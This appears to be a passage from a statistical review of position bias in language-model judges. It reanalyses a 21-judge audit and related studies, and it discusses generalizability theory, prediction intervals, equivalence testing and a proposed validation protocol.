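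MT-Bench flip rates are a poor predictor of flip rates on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 flip at nearly the same rate on MT-Bench (12.7% and 12.3%), but on JudgeBench GPT-4o-mini flips more than twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Bias figures that exceed the flips

The published biases range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues define the measure as |P(A wins) − 0.5| over both orders, which is the net bias. Only flips can move it away from zero, so it can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so its net bias can be at most 0.095, about half the published figure. Of the 17 judges with published flip rates, nine have a published bias above half their flip rate.

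One possible explanation is that the published bias figures are twice the net bias. For the four judges furthest above the limit, the published bias almost equals the flip rate: 0.192 and 0.189 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.125 and 0.122 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.094 and 0.088 for DeepSeek V3.2, and 0.038 and 0.035 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Doubling would produce this pattern if nearly all of each judge's flips favored one slot. The bias may be slightly higher than the flip rate because the researchers used separate calls to measure the two.

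Another possibility is that the calculation counted a tie as a loss for the first slot. A judge that often declared ties would then look biased even if the order had no effect on its verdicts. This error may have changed the ranking of the judges, whereas doubling the figures would have changed only the sizes of the biases. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would show which explanation is correct.

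Qwen 3 8B is the clearest case of a judge that is consistent but biased. Of the 17 judges with published flip rates, it had both the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) and the highest flip rate on MT-Bench.

### With reasoning switched off

Many of the newer models can reason at length before they answer. Norman and colleagues switched this off where they could, to keep the judges comparable and to prevent long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. Their results therefore don't describe how these models judge with reasoning switched on, which is how people often use them.

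Both Gemini Pro models could still reason for up to 128 tokens, and the settings list no restriction on reasoning for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. All four have a published bias below 0.04. The four most biased judges (Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4) can all reason but weren't allowed to.

This is only a hint, since Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) also ran without reasoning, yet had biases of only 0.004 and 0.013. But it undermines the audit's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had biases of 0.002 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues present this gap as variation within one model family, but the two judges also ran under different reasoning settings, and the audit doesn't show which difference explains the gap.

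### Seven predictions

The researchers recorded seven predictions internally on 14 April 2026 and don't claim that this amounts to preregistration. Several of the predictions concern Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Prediction | Researchers' verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement will still far exceed kappa for frontier judges | confirmed | Gap of 34–41 points on MT-Bench |
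| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 will have a position bias below 0.05 | partly confirmed | Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did |
| Some judge will move at least three places between benchmarks | confirmed | Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 20th |
| Kappa on MT-Bench will span at most 5 points | partly confirmed | 13.5 points, or 6.5 among the top ten |
| Kappa on RewardBench will be at most 0.05 | refuted | 0.62 to 0.90 |
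| Flip rates will rise at least 1.5-fold from MT-Bench to JudgeBench | confirmed for 7 of 16 | See below |
| Some judge will combine reliability above 0.95 with a bias above 0.10 | confirmed | Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

By that date, the researchers had already tested the older judges, including Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the last prediction described data they already had. The prediction failed on new data, as none of the ten frontier judges they tested afterwards met both conditions.

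The flip-rate prediction also did worse on the new judges. In the published table, six of the seven judges tested before the prediction was made reach the 1.5-fold threshold, but only four of the ten tested afterward do. That makes ten of 17 judges, not the reported seven of 16. Seven is the number whose flip rate at least doubled, so the researchers may have applied the wrong cutoff.

The fourth prediction did not meet its own threshold, even among the top ten. The result for the second provides little evidence about reasoning models, since two of the three had their reasoning switched off and the only one that passed could still reason a little.

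The first "confirmation" depends heavily on how the researchers counted ties. GPT-4o (May 2024) agreed with the experts on 83% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only 0.45. If chance agreement is about a third, as the researchers assume, 83% agreement should give a kappa of (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.75. The researchers left the pairs that people called ties out of the 83% but apparently included them in the kappa. Soumik included ties in both figures and found 65% agreement and a kappa of 0.44 for the same model. About half of the gap between agreement and kappa therefore comes from the ties, not from the correction for chance.

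The refuted prediction is the most useful one for anyone building a test. RewardBench's standard loader puts the better answer first in every pair. Because the correct label is always the same, kappa is zero for every judge, however good, and a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% on raw agreement. Kappa became informative once Norman and colleagues randomised the order.

### Single judges in several studies

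The audit held the prompt constant. To learn more about a single judge, we have to compare studies that differ in both prompts and data.

GPT-4o-mini has the longest record, though part of it is weaker than it looks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave the model 29 questions and asked it 50 times per question which of two answers was better. It chose answer A in the majority of trials on 21 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a significant preference for the first position (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) did so on 17 of the 29, which is compatible with no preference.

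But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A, and GPT-4o wrote every answer B. If A always came first, the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of authorship. The methods section says the order varied at random between calls. In that case, if the count records which answer won, 21 of 29 reflects a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers rather than for a position. If the count records which position won, the 96% agreement among verdicts on the median question would mean that the judge almost ignored the content, which is hard to reconcile with a flip rate of 12.7% on MT-Bench. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result.

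Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. They had three judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature zero, with ties allowed, and counted the pairs whose verdict depended on the order. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such pairs and chose the second slot both times in 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908, choosing the second slot both times in 794 and the first slot both times in one.

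The third judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026), had only 142. It still has a small bias towards the second slot, though Zhang and colleagues call it effectively position-invariant. Its flips split 68 to 38 in favour of that slot, which chance would rarely produce (McNemar's χ² ≈ 8.5).

| Judge | Data | Study | Verdicts that depended on order | Slot favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 12.7% | Direction not published |
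| GPT-4o-mini | 29 questions | Yagubyan | Not measured | "A" on 21 questions |
| GPT-4o-mini | SummEval | Zhang and colleagues | 329 pairs | Second, 273 to 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | *Guardian* summaries | Zarei and colleagues | 28–46% | Second |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 12.3% | Direction not published |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SummEval | Zhang and colleagues | 908 pairs | Second, 794 to 1 |
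| GPT-oss 120B | MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 5.2% | Direction not published |
| GPT-oss 120B | *Guardian* summaries | Zarei and colleagues | 24–25% | First, if the article comes first |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 7.7% | Direction not published |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | Shi and colleagues | 20% | First, slightly |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DevBench | Shi and colleagues | 11% | First, slightly |
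| Qwen 3 8B | MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 18.9% | Direction not published |
| Qwen 3 8B | MT-Bench | *Will the Judge Flip?* | 17% | Direction not compared |

(The *Guardian* figures come from prompts that required a winner. The SummEval counts include pairs in which the judge declared a tie in one order only.)

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the widest contrast. Its published bias on MT-Bench is 0.041, which is unremarkable among the 21 judges, and its flip rate there is nearly the same as GPT-4o-mini's. On SummEval, however, it had almost three times as many order-dependent pairs as GPT-4o-mini. Someone choosing between the two to judge summaries could not have predicted this difference from their MT-Bench figures.

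We can't tell whether the summaries caused this. Two summaries of one article are often close in quality, which leaves more room for a slot effect, but the two teams also used different prompts, and the place of the article in the prompt can reverse a bias. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 303 MT-Bench pairs with the protocol they had used for SummEval. The slot effect on those pairs would have shown whether the bias changes when only the data change, but they report how well their method predicted human votes instead.

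Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, when judging summaries with ties allowed, preferred the one in the second slot. Zarei and colleagues found the same preference, but it reversed when they offered a tie and put the article last, so their study does not clearly replicate the result.

Studies that use the same benchmark can still run different tests. Two studies had Llama 3.3 70B judge answers to the same MT-Bench questions, but one found a flip rate of 7.7% and the other 20%. Shi and colleagues compared every model's answers with those of Vicuna-13B and didn't allow ties, while Norman and colleagues used the pairs that human experts had voted on.

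Qwen 3 8B shows that flip rates can replicate. Its rates in the audit, 18.9% on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench, are close to the 17% and 37% that a separate team reported in *Will the Judge Flip?*

For GPT-5.4 the studies disagree. It is the fourth most biased judge in the audit, yet it showed no detectable order effect in *LLMAdBench*.

Ignoring position effects can also distort comparisons between judges. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a model that gives each judge its own position effect and sensitivity, which is how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdicts. If the model leaves out position, a judge with a strong position effect looks as if it can't tell good answers from bad ones. In a calculation with exact probabilities, a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 appeared to have a sensitivity of 0.528. With real data, Mixtral-8x7B (December 2023) was the second least sensitive of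 20 judges without the position term and ranked 15th with it.

Including the term improved predictions of held-out verdicts on all four datasets tested, so position effects are stable enough within a dataset to be worth estimating. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are a reason to doubt that an estimate from one dataset would help on another.

### An early non-finding

Not every early study found position bias. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-32K (2023) and human annotators compare 30 models' answers in ten Indian languages. The study repeated about 10% of the comparisons, roughly 2,000, with the answers swapped. GPT-4-32K and the humans each kept the same verdict after the swap more than 90% of the time on average, and the researchers conclude that neither had much bias toward a position or an option name.

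This result is consistent with the wide quality gaps between the candidates, which ranged from GPT-4o to Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B performed poorly in every language, so many of the comparisons were easy. The result is therefore good evidence about this leaderboard, but only weak evidence about pairs that are close in quality.

GPT-4-32K probably also judged the IQ2 debates, where swapping slots and labels changed the winner in at least 90% of cases. If it was the same model, its flip rate went from below 10% to at least 90% with a different prompt and texts.

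### The case that position bias is fading

Soumik calls position bias negligible in current models, with a score of at most 0.04 for all five judges. The score comes from 50 pairs of identical answers, a test that a judge can pass by declaring a tie. The study is dated 2026 but ran between April and June 2025, on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025).

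On MT-Bench, however, Soumik found that counting contradictory verdicts from the two orders as ties raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 12 to 54. The extra ties must be pairs whose two verdicts differed, so the share of order-dependent pairs was at least about 8% for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest, and 18% for GPT-4o, the highest. Soumik distinguishes this "position sensitivity" from position bias. Some of it may be noise or cancel out between the slots, but it still changes individual verdicts.

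The audit allows a rough check across generations. The table groups its judges by year of release.

| Released | Judges (with flip rates) | Median published bias, MT-Bench | Median flip rate, MT-Bench | Median flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 (2) | 0.052 | 10.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 9 (7) | 0.050 | 8.8% | 18.1% |
| 2026 | 8 (8) | 0.018 | 9.6% | 11.3% |

Newer judges flip much less on JudgeBench but no less on MT-Bench. We would expect this if they had mainly become better at finding the correct answer, which helps only on questions that have one. The groups are small and mix cheap models with expensive ones, so the medians are only a rough guide. Progress also isn't uniform, since GPT-5.4 has a larger published bias than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older.

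In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff give the strongest evidence that position bias is fading. They ran old and new judges on the same pairs with the same prompt, taken from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. CALM always puts the better answer first, so they shuffled the order. They then swapped the answers in 439 pairs, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the prompt without swapping. The difference, called the excess, is the share of verdicts that changed because of the order.

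| Judges | Released | Excess changes per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | In use by 2023 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | at most 6 |

The data and prompt are constant here, so the drop must come from the judges or their settings. The prompt tells every judge to ignore the order, and the newer models may follow that instruction better. They also agreed with the reference verdicts on 72–80% of these pairs, compared with 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. As on JudgeBench, an answer's position has less effect when the judge has a clearer preference. The pairs are public, so the newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

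The researchers report a bias only when the whole 95% interval lies above 5 per 100. No 2026 judge met that rule, but an estimated excess of up to 6 per 100 doesn't rule out a bias of that size. The excess also leaves out noise, which still affects users. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, so a swap could change up to 15%.

### The slot effect returns in decision models

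That study mainly concerns a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and writes no text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, all released shortly before the study, and found position bias in every one. The excess was 8 for Jev 1.13 and 24 for Tev1 4B.

Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which showed little position bias when it wrote an explanation before its verdict. The bias returned when developers turned the model into one that answers directly. The cause could be the extra training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read out, and the study can't separate them. A model with little position bias when used one way may show more when used another way. This matters commercially because the decision models cost about one thirty-seventh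 as much per judgment as the 2026 language models.

Sensitivity to length has not faded in the same way. All five 2026 judges marked down the better answer when the researchers padded it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. CALM's test would not have detected this, because it pads only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues count the new result as a bias, but that is debatable. Both answers in these pairs are correct and complete, and the better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. Padding can remove that advantage, so a judge that changes its verdict may be right.

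## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the second slot on the SummEval news summaries by 794 pairs to one, which leaves no doubt that it is biased on those texts. That count is weak evidence about how the model would judge debates, and no evidence about other judges. A broader claim needs a test with more texts, prompts or judges, depending on which of these the claim extends to.

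| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Order changed this verdict | Several calls in each order | One call in each order |
| This judge is biased on these texts | All the texts in both orders, with repeated calls to measure noise | Any number of calls in one order |
| This judge is biased on debates | Many debates from several sources | Thousands of verdicts on a few debates |
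| Judges in general are biased | Many judges from different developers, with several prompts and datasets | One judge on any number of texts |
| The bias has this direction or size | A signed estimate with its uncertainty and, for new data, a prediction interval | A flip rate or an absolute value |
| There is no bias that matters | An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance | A non-significant result |

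### One changed verdict

Someone might object that a single changed verdict is enough to prove a judge has a fault, which makes replication irrelevant. If the judge picks X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, whatever the results on other datasets.

This is correct for the claim that a bias exists, provided that the order caused the change. Repeating the calls in both orders can check that. Suppose the judge names X in all five new calls with X first, and Y in all five with Y first. If order made no difference, five verdicts for X and five for Y would split completely by order in only 2 of 252 possible arrangements, or 0.8% of the time. The excess that Lukassen and colleagues calculate is the same check for whole datasets.

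But one pair can't show the direction of the bias, because a judge may favour the first slot on some subjects and the second on others. It also can't show how often order changes the verdict. The rate could be one in a thousand or one in three, and that determines whether a second call for every pair is worthwhile.

Choosing the right correction also requires knowing more than that a bias exists. Judging each pair in both orders is a sensible precaution in any case, but counting contradictory verdicts as ties can backfire, as it did on LLMBar. Subtracting an estimated position effect requires knowing its direction and size, measured on texts like the ones the judge will see.

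### 369 participants and four stories

In the detective-story debates of October 2026, human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 participants and report p < 0.001, but they used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in all 17 debates about each story. The table gives accuracy by story for the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

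| Story | Side that spoke first | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False | 51% |

The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so a general preference for the first speaker would not favour the truth. The researchers write that this balance lets them estimate the effect of position without confounding. But nobody saw the quarterback debate with the true side second, or the briefcase debate with the true side first. The two stories in which the true side spoke first may be easier, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of position.

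The p-value treats the participants as the sample, so it applies to new people reading the same debates. For a claim about detective stories in general, the sample is only four stories. Even if order had no effect, one of the six ways to choose which two stories put the true side first would pick the two easiest, and recruiting more participants would not change that. Treating the four percentages in the table as the data gives a gap of 29 points with a 95% interval from −20 to +78.

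Six language models showed the opposite pattern on the same stories when they judged the four unmanipulated debates while the researchers were preparing the study. They gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 when the true side spoke first and 8 out of 12 when it spoke second. The models may favour the last speaker, or they may find different stories difficult. This design can't separate the two explanations for either models or people.

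Reversing the order within each story would separate them. This might not have required new speeches, because the debaters replied to a fixed summary of the opponent's claims instead of the opponent's actual words. The study's main result is better supported, because the researchers manipulated each side in every story. But its 95% interval, from 2.9 to 14.2 points, comes from resampling participants, so it applies only to these four stories.

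Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts, Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers commit it when they test a few words or sentences and draw conclusions about language in general, ignoring how much the results vary between items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-imaging experiments, points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many routinely compare equally small sets of stimuli.

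The mistake is even easier to make with language-model judges because verdicts are so easy to collect. Running 50 prompts 50 times each on four debates produces 10,000 verdicts. Suppose the slot effect varies between debates with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four debates, the standard error is at least 10/√4 = 5 points and the 95% interval is about ±16 points, however many verdicts the researcher collects on each debate. A hundred debates would narrow the interval to about ±2 points.

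### Texts, prompts, judges and runs

Generalizability theory, from educational testing, extends this reasoning to everything that varies in a test. It splits score variance into components, one for each source of variation and one for each combination of sources. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies it to 120 simulated texts, each rated by three judges using four prompts, with five runs for each pair of judge and prompt.

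Differences between the texts that hold across prompts and judges account for 67.5% of the variance. This is the signal. The largest source of error, at 9.5%, is that judges disagree about which texts are better. Differences between runs, together with anything unexplained, account for 6.7%. The error in a text's ranking, in squared scale points, is:

> error = 0.052/*p* + 0.154/*j* + 0.072/*pj* + 0.108/*pjr*

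Here *p*, *j* and *r* are the numbers of prompts, judges and runs. The four terms are disagreement between prompts, disagreement between judges, disagreement specific to particular combinations of prompt and judge, and noise between runs. The generalizability coefficient is the signal (1.089) divided by the sum of the signal and the error, so a value of 1 would mean the ranking contains no error.

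| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Calls per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Extra runs help least because *r* appears only in the last term. Agreement between runs was 0.91–0.94 for every combination of prompt and judge, so anyone who checked only this would have overestimated how well the ranking holds with another prompt or judge.

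A test of one judge with one prompt can't show how much of the result comes from the judge and how much from the texts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. A common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts that were correct by construction. In simulations that held the model's error rate constant, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

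### Judges as a fixed set or a sample

The calculation so far treats the three judges as a sample from a larger population. If a team intends to use exactly these three and makes no claim about others, they are a fixed set. Their particular preferences are then part of what the team is measuring, and the tutorial's coefficient for four prompts, three judges and one run rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The 0.98 is valid only for claims about these three judges.

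*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats texts and prompts as samples but judges as fixed, because researchers usually choose their judges deliberately. This is reasonable for a team validating the judge it will use, but not for the claim that "language-model judges prefer the first answer", which also covers untested models.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula that shows the difference. If a panel has *T* judges and a test uses *K* of them, the variance due to the choice of judges is:

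> σ²/*K* × (*T* − *K*)/(*T* − 1)

σ² measures how much the judges differ. With one judge from a panel of five, the variance is σ². With two it is 0.375σ², and with all five it is zero because no judge is left out. For a claim about a large population of judges, the second factor is close to 1, so the variance with the same five judges is about 0.2σ². In both cases, any bias that all five share remains in the panel's average.

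Several judges from one developer also provide less evidence than the same number from different developers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared five open models and found 2.17 times as much disagreement between model families as within them.

### Why more texts can't replace judges

Anand studied how reliably a benchmark separates systems when a judge scores one answer at a time. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches a ceiling:

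> ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

The second term in the denominator is the judge's bias toward particular systems. Adding more questions measures this bias more precisely but does not average it out.

On MT-Bench questions with a general scoring prompt, Anand found that the ceiling for a single judge was 0.798 when he considered six current judges, and 0.600 when he added three more, including a deliberately weak one. A single judge therefore couldn't reach the conventional standard of 0.8 with any number of questions, while five of the current judges could reach it with 30 questions. Because the ceiling depends on which judges are included, a claim about "judges" should specify the population it covers.

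When Anand used pairwise comparisons, the ceiling rose to 0.986, because the four judges largely agreed on which systems were better once he had averaged both orders. One judge is therefore enough for some claims. But the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often in the first slot than in the second, and this advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Judges may agree about the systems they compare but differ in how much position affects their verdicts. If the position effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, a test with four judges estimates the average effect for judges in general with a standard error of at least 4 points. Increasing the number of texts from a thousand to a million wouldn't lower that minimum.

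### Predicting the result on a sixth dataset

Datasets can be a fixed set or a sample too. Suppose one judge has slot effects of +12, +4, −3, +9 and +1 percentage points on five datasets, each with a standard error of 3. A positive number favours the first slot. (These figures are invented.)

1. The mean effect is (12 + 4 − 3 + 9 + 1)/5 = 4.6 points.
2. The standard deviation of the five results is 6.0 points. Sampling error alone would produce about 3, so the effect probably differs between datasets.
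3. The standard error of the mean is 6.0/√5 ≈ 2.7. With five results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The interval is 4.6 ± 7.5, or −3 to +12.
4. The observed variance of 36.3 includes sampling error of 3² = 9. Subtracting it leaves 27.3, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 5.2 points.
5. A new dataset adds its own deviation to the uncertainty about the mean. The combined variance is 27.3 + 7.3 = 34.6, with a square root of 5.9. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a prediction interval of 4.6 ± 16.3, or about −12 to +21.

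The interval in step 3 is for the average effect over all such datasets, while the one in step 5 is for the true effect on the next dataset. Someone about to use the judge on new texts needs the second interval. These figures imply roughly a one-in-four chance that the judge would favour the second slot on the next dataset.

If we treat the five datasets as a fixed set, the standard error of their average is only 3/√5 ≈ 1.3, and the interval runs from +2 to +7. The judge is therefore biased toward the first slot on average across these five, but the data don't establish this for datasets in general.

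More texts in each dataset would hardly narrow the prediction interval, which would be about −11 to +20 even without sampling error. Twenty datasets with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval for the mean to +2 to +7, but the prediction interval would still be −7 to +16. We could then be confident about the average direction, but not about the direction on the next dataset.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, distinguish the mean effect from the whole distribution of effects and propose a simple prediction interval of this kind. Their version sets the degrees of freedom to the number of datasets minus two, which would widen the example interval to about −14 to +23. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for that choice, so the exact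 endpoints deserve little weight.

The estimated spread between datasets is also very rough. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* warns that a prediction interval doesn't convey this uncertainty and recommends also reporting a confidence interval for the spread. In the example, that confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points. The calculation also assumes that the next dataset is comparable to the first five, so we couldn't use five sets of news summaries to predict results on debates.

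### Evidence that a bias is absent

A non-significant result may mean the bias is tiny or the sample was too small to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes between these cases. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest bias that would matter in use, and then runs two tests, one for whether the effect is above the negative margin and one for whether it is below the positive margin. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

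Here are four invented results with a margin of 5 points:

| Estimated slot effect | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | No bias that matters |
| 1 | −7.2 to 9.2 | No | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | A bias too small to matter |
| 9 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Yes | A bias that matters |

The first two rows have the same estimate and neither is statistically significant, but only the first is evidence that the bias is absent. The third row is also a good result for the judge, although a paper that reported only significance would list the judge as biased.

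*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses such a test to check that texts rewritten to provoke a judge's biases were as good as the originals. Three people compared each of 250 pairs per type of bias on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3. The researchers note that this doesn't demonstrate equal quality, so they also tested whether the averages were within 0.30 of 3, a margin they had set beforehand, and found that all eight were.

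A researcher who doesn't set a margin in advance can always find one wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would satisfy, but treats these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be. One repetition with another model had an estimate close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations. But with only 33 cases, the smallest passing margin was 0.43, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

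The margin should be based on the decision that the judge's results will inform. Anand collected 53 published improvements in win rate and found a median of 7 points. If one system always came first, a slot effect of 5 points would account for most of a 7-point improvement, so a margin of 2 might be more suitable than 5.

A smaller margin takes many more pairs. If the true slot effect is zero, the number of swapped pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately:

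> *N* = flip rate × (2.93/margin)²

With a flip rate of 15%, a margin of 5 points requires about 510 pairs and a margin of 2 points about 3,200. Both figures assume independent texts and are enough for a claim about only one kind of data. An average effect near zero doesn't show that order never changes a verdict, because preferences for different slots can cancel out. That claim needs a separate margin for the share of verdicts that order changes.

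### A five-step validation protocol

After auditing 21 judges, Norman and colleagues proposed a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for anyone about to deploy a judge.

| Step | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report agreement corrected for chance | A better measure of accuracy | Nothing in it concerns bias |
| Judge pairs in both orders and report \|P(A wins) − 0.5\| | Detects an overall lean toward one slot | The direction, the uncertainty, flips that cancel out, and separate label effects |
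| Repeat identical calls at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off | Measures noise | Noise at other temperatures |
| Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers | Tests the judge on different kinds of task | An explicit requirement to measure bias on both |
| If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Catches judges that are consistent but biased | A limit for less consistent judges, and a test that includes uncertainty |

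The protocol is a good basis for claiming that a judge is biased on particular texts. Its instruction about caching is important. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models initially returned stored responses to 99.8% of the repeated calls, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

The protocol does not provide enough evidence for claims about new data. Norman and colleagues call their agreement figures "population statistics" for each benchmark, which is accurate if the figures aren't applied to other texts. Their position-bias figures cover only MT-Bench. Measuring bias on two benchmarks would reveal a large difference between them, but two results are too few for a useful prediction interval. Higgins and colleagues' version of the interval would have zero degrees of freedom, and even the version in the example would have a multiplier of 12.7 instead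 of 2.78.

The limit of 0.10 is also loose. By the protocol's definition, it allows a candidate to win almost 20 percentage points more often in the first slot than in the second. The 8.6-point advantage that Anand measured corresponds to a bias of 0.043, so it would pass even though it is larger than the median published improvement. Even if the audit's published figures are twice the net bias, as its flip rates suggest, a limit of 0.10 on that scale would still allow a 10-point advantage.

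The last step also depends on which texts the team uses to measure reliability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 on MT-Bench, which would trigger the check, but 0.915 on JudgeBench, which would not. A judge's consistency shouldn't determine whether its bias has to stay within a limit.

Most of these gaps would take little work to close. The data already include both orders, so a team can report the signed slot effect with an interval calculated by resampling whole questions. It can then require the entire interval to lie within a margin suited to its purpose. Measuring bias on the second benchmark and adding a second prompt would take more calls but no new human labels. If the judge is meant for debates, the data should include at least some debates.

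Norman and colleagues suggest, as future work, a full variance-components analysis that treats runs, texts and answer order as random effects. Order should instead be a fixed effect, because a pair has only two possible orders and the test uses both. The analysis should estimate the direction and size of the order effect and let its strength vary randomly across texts.
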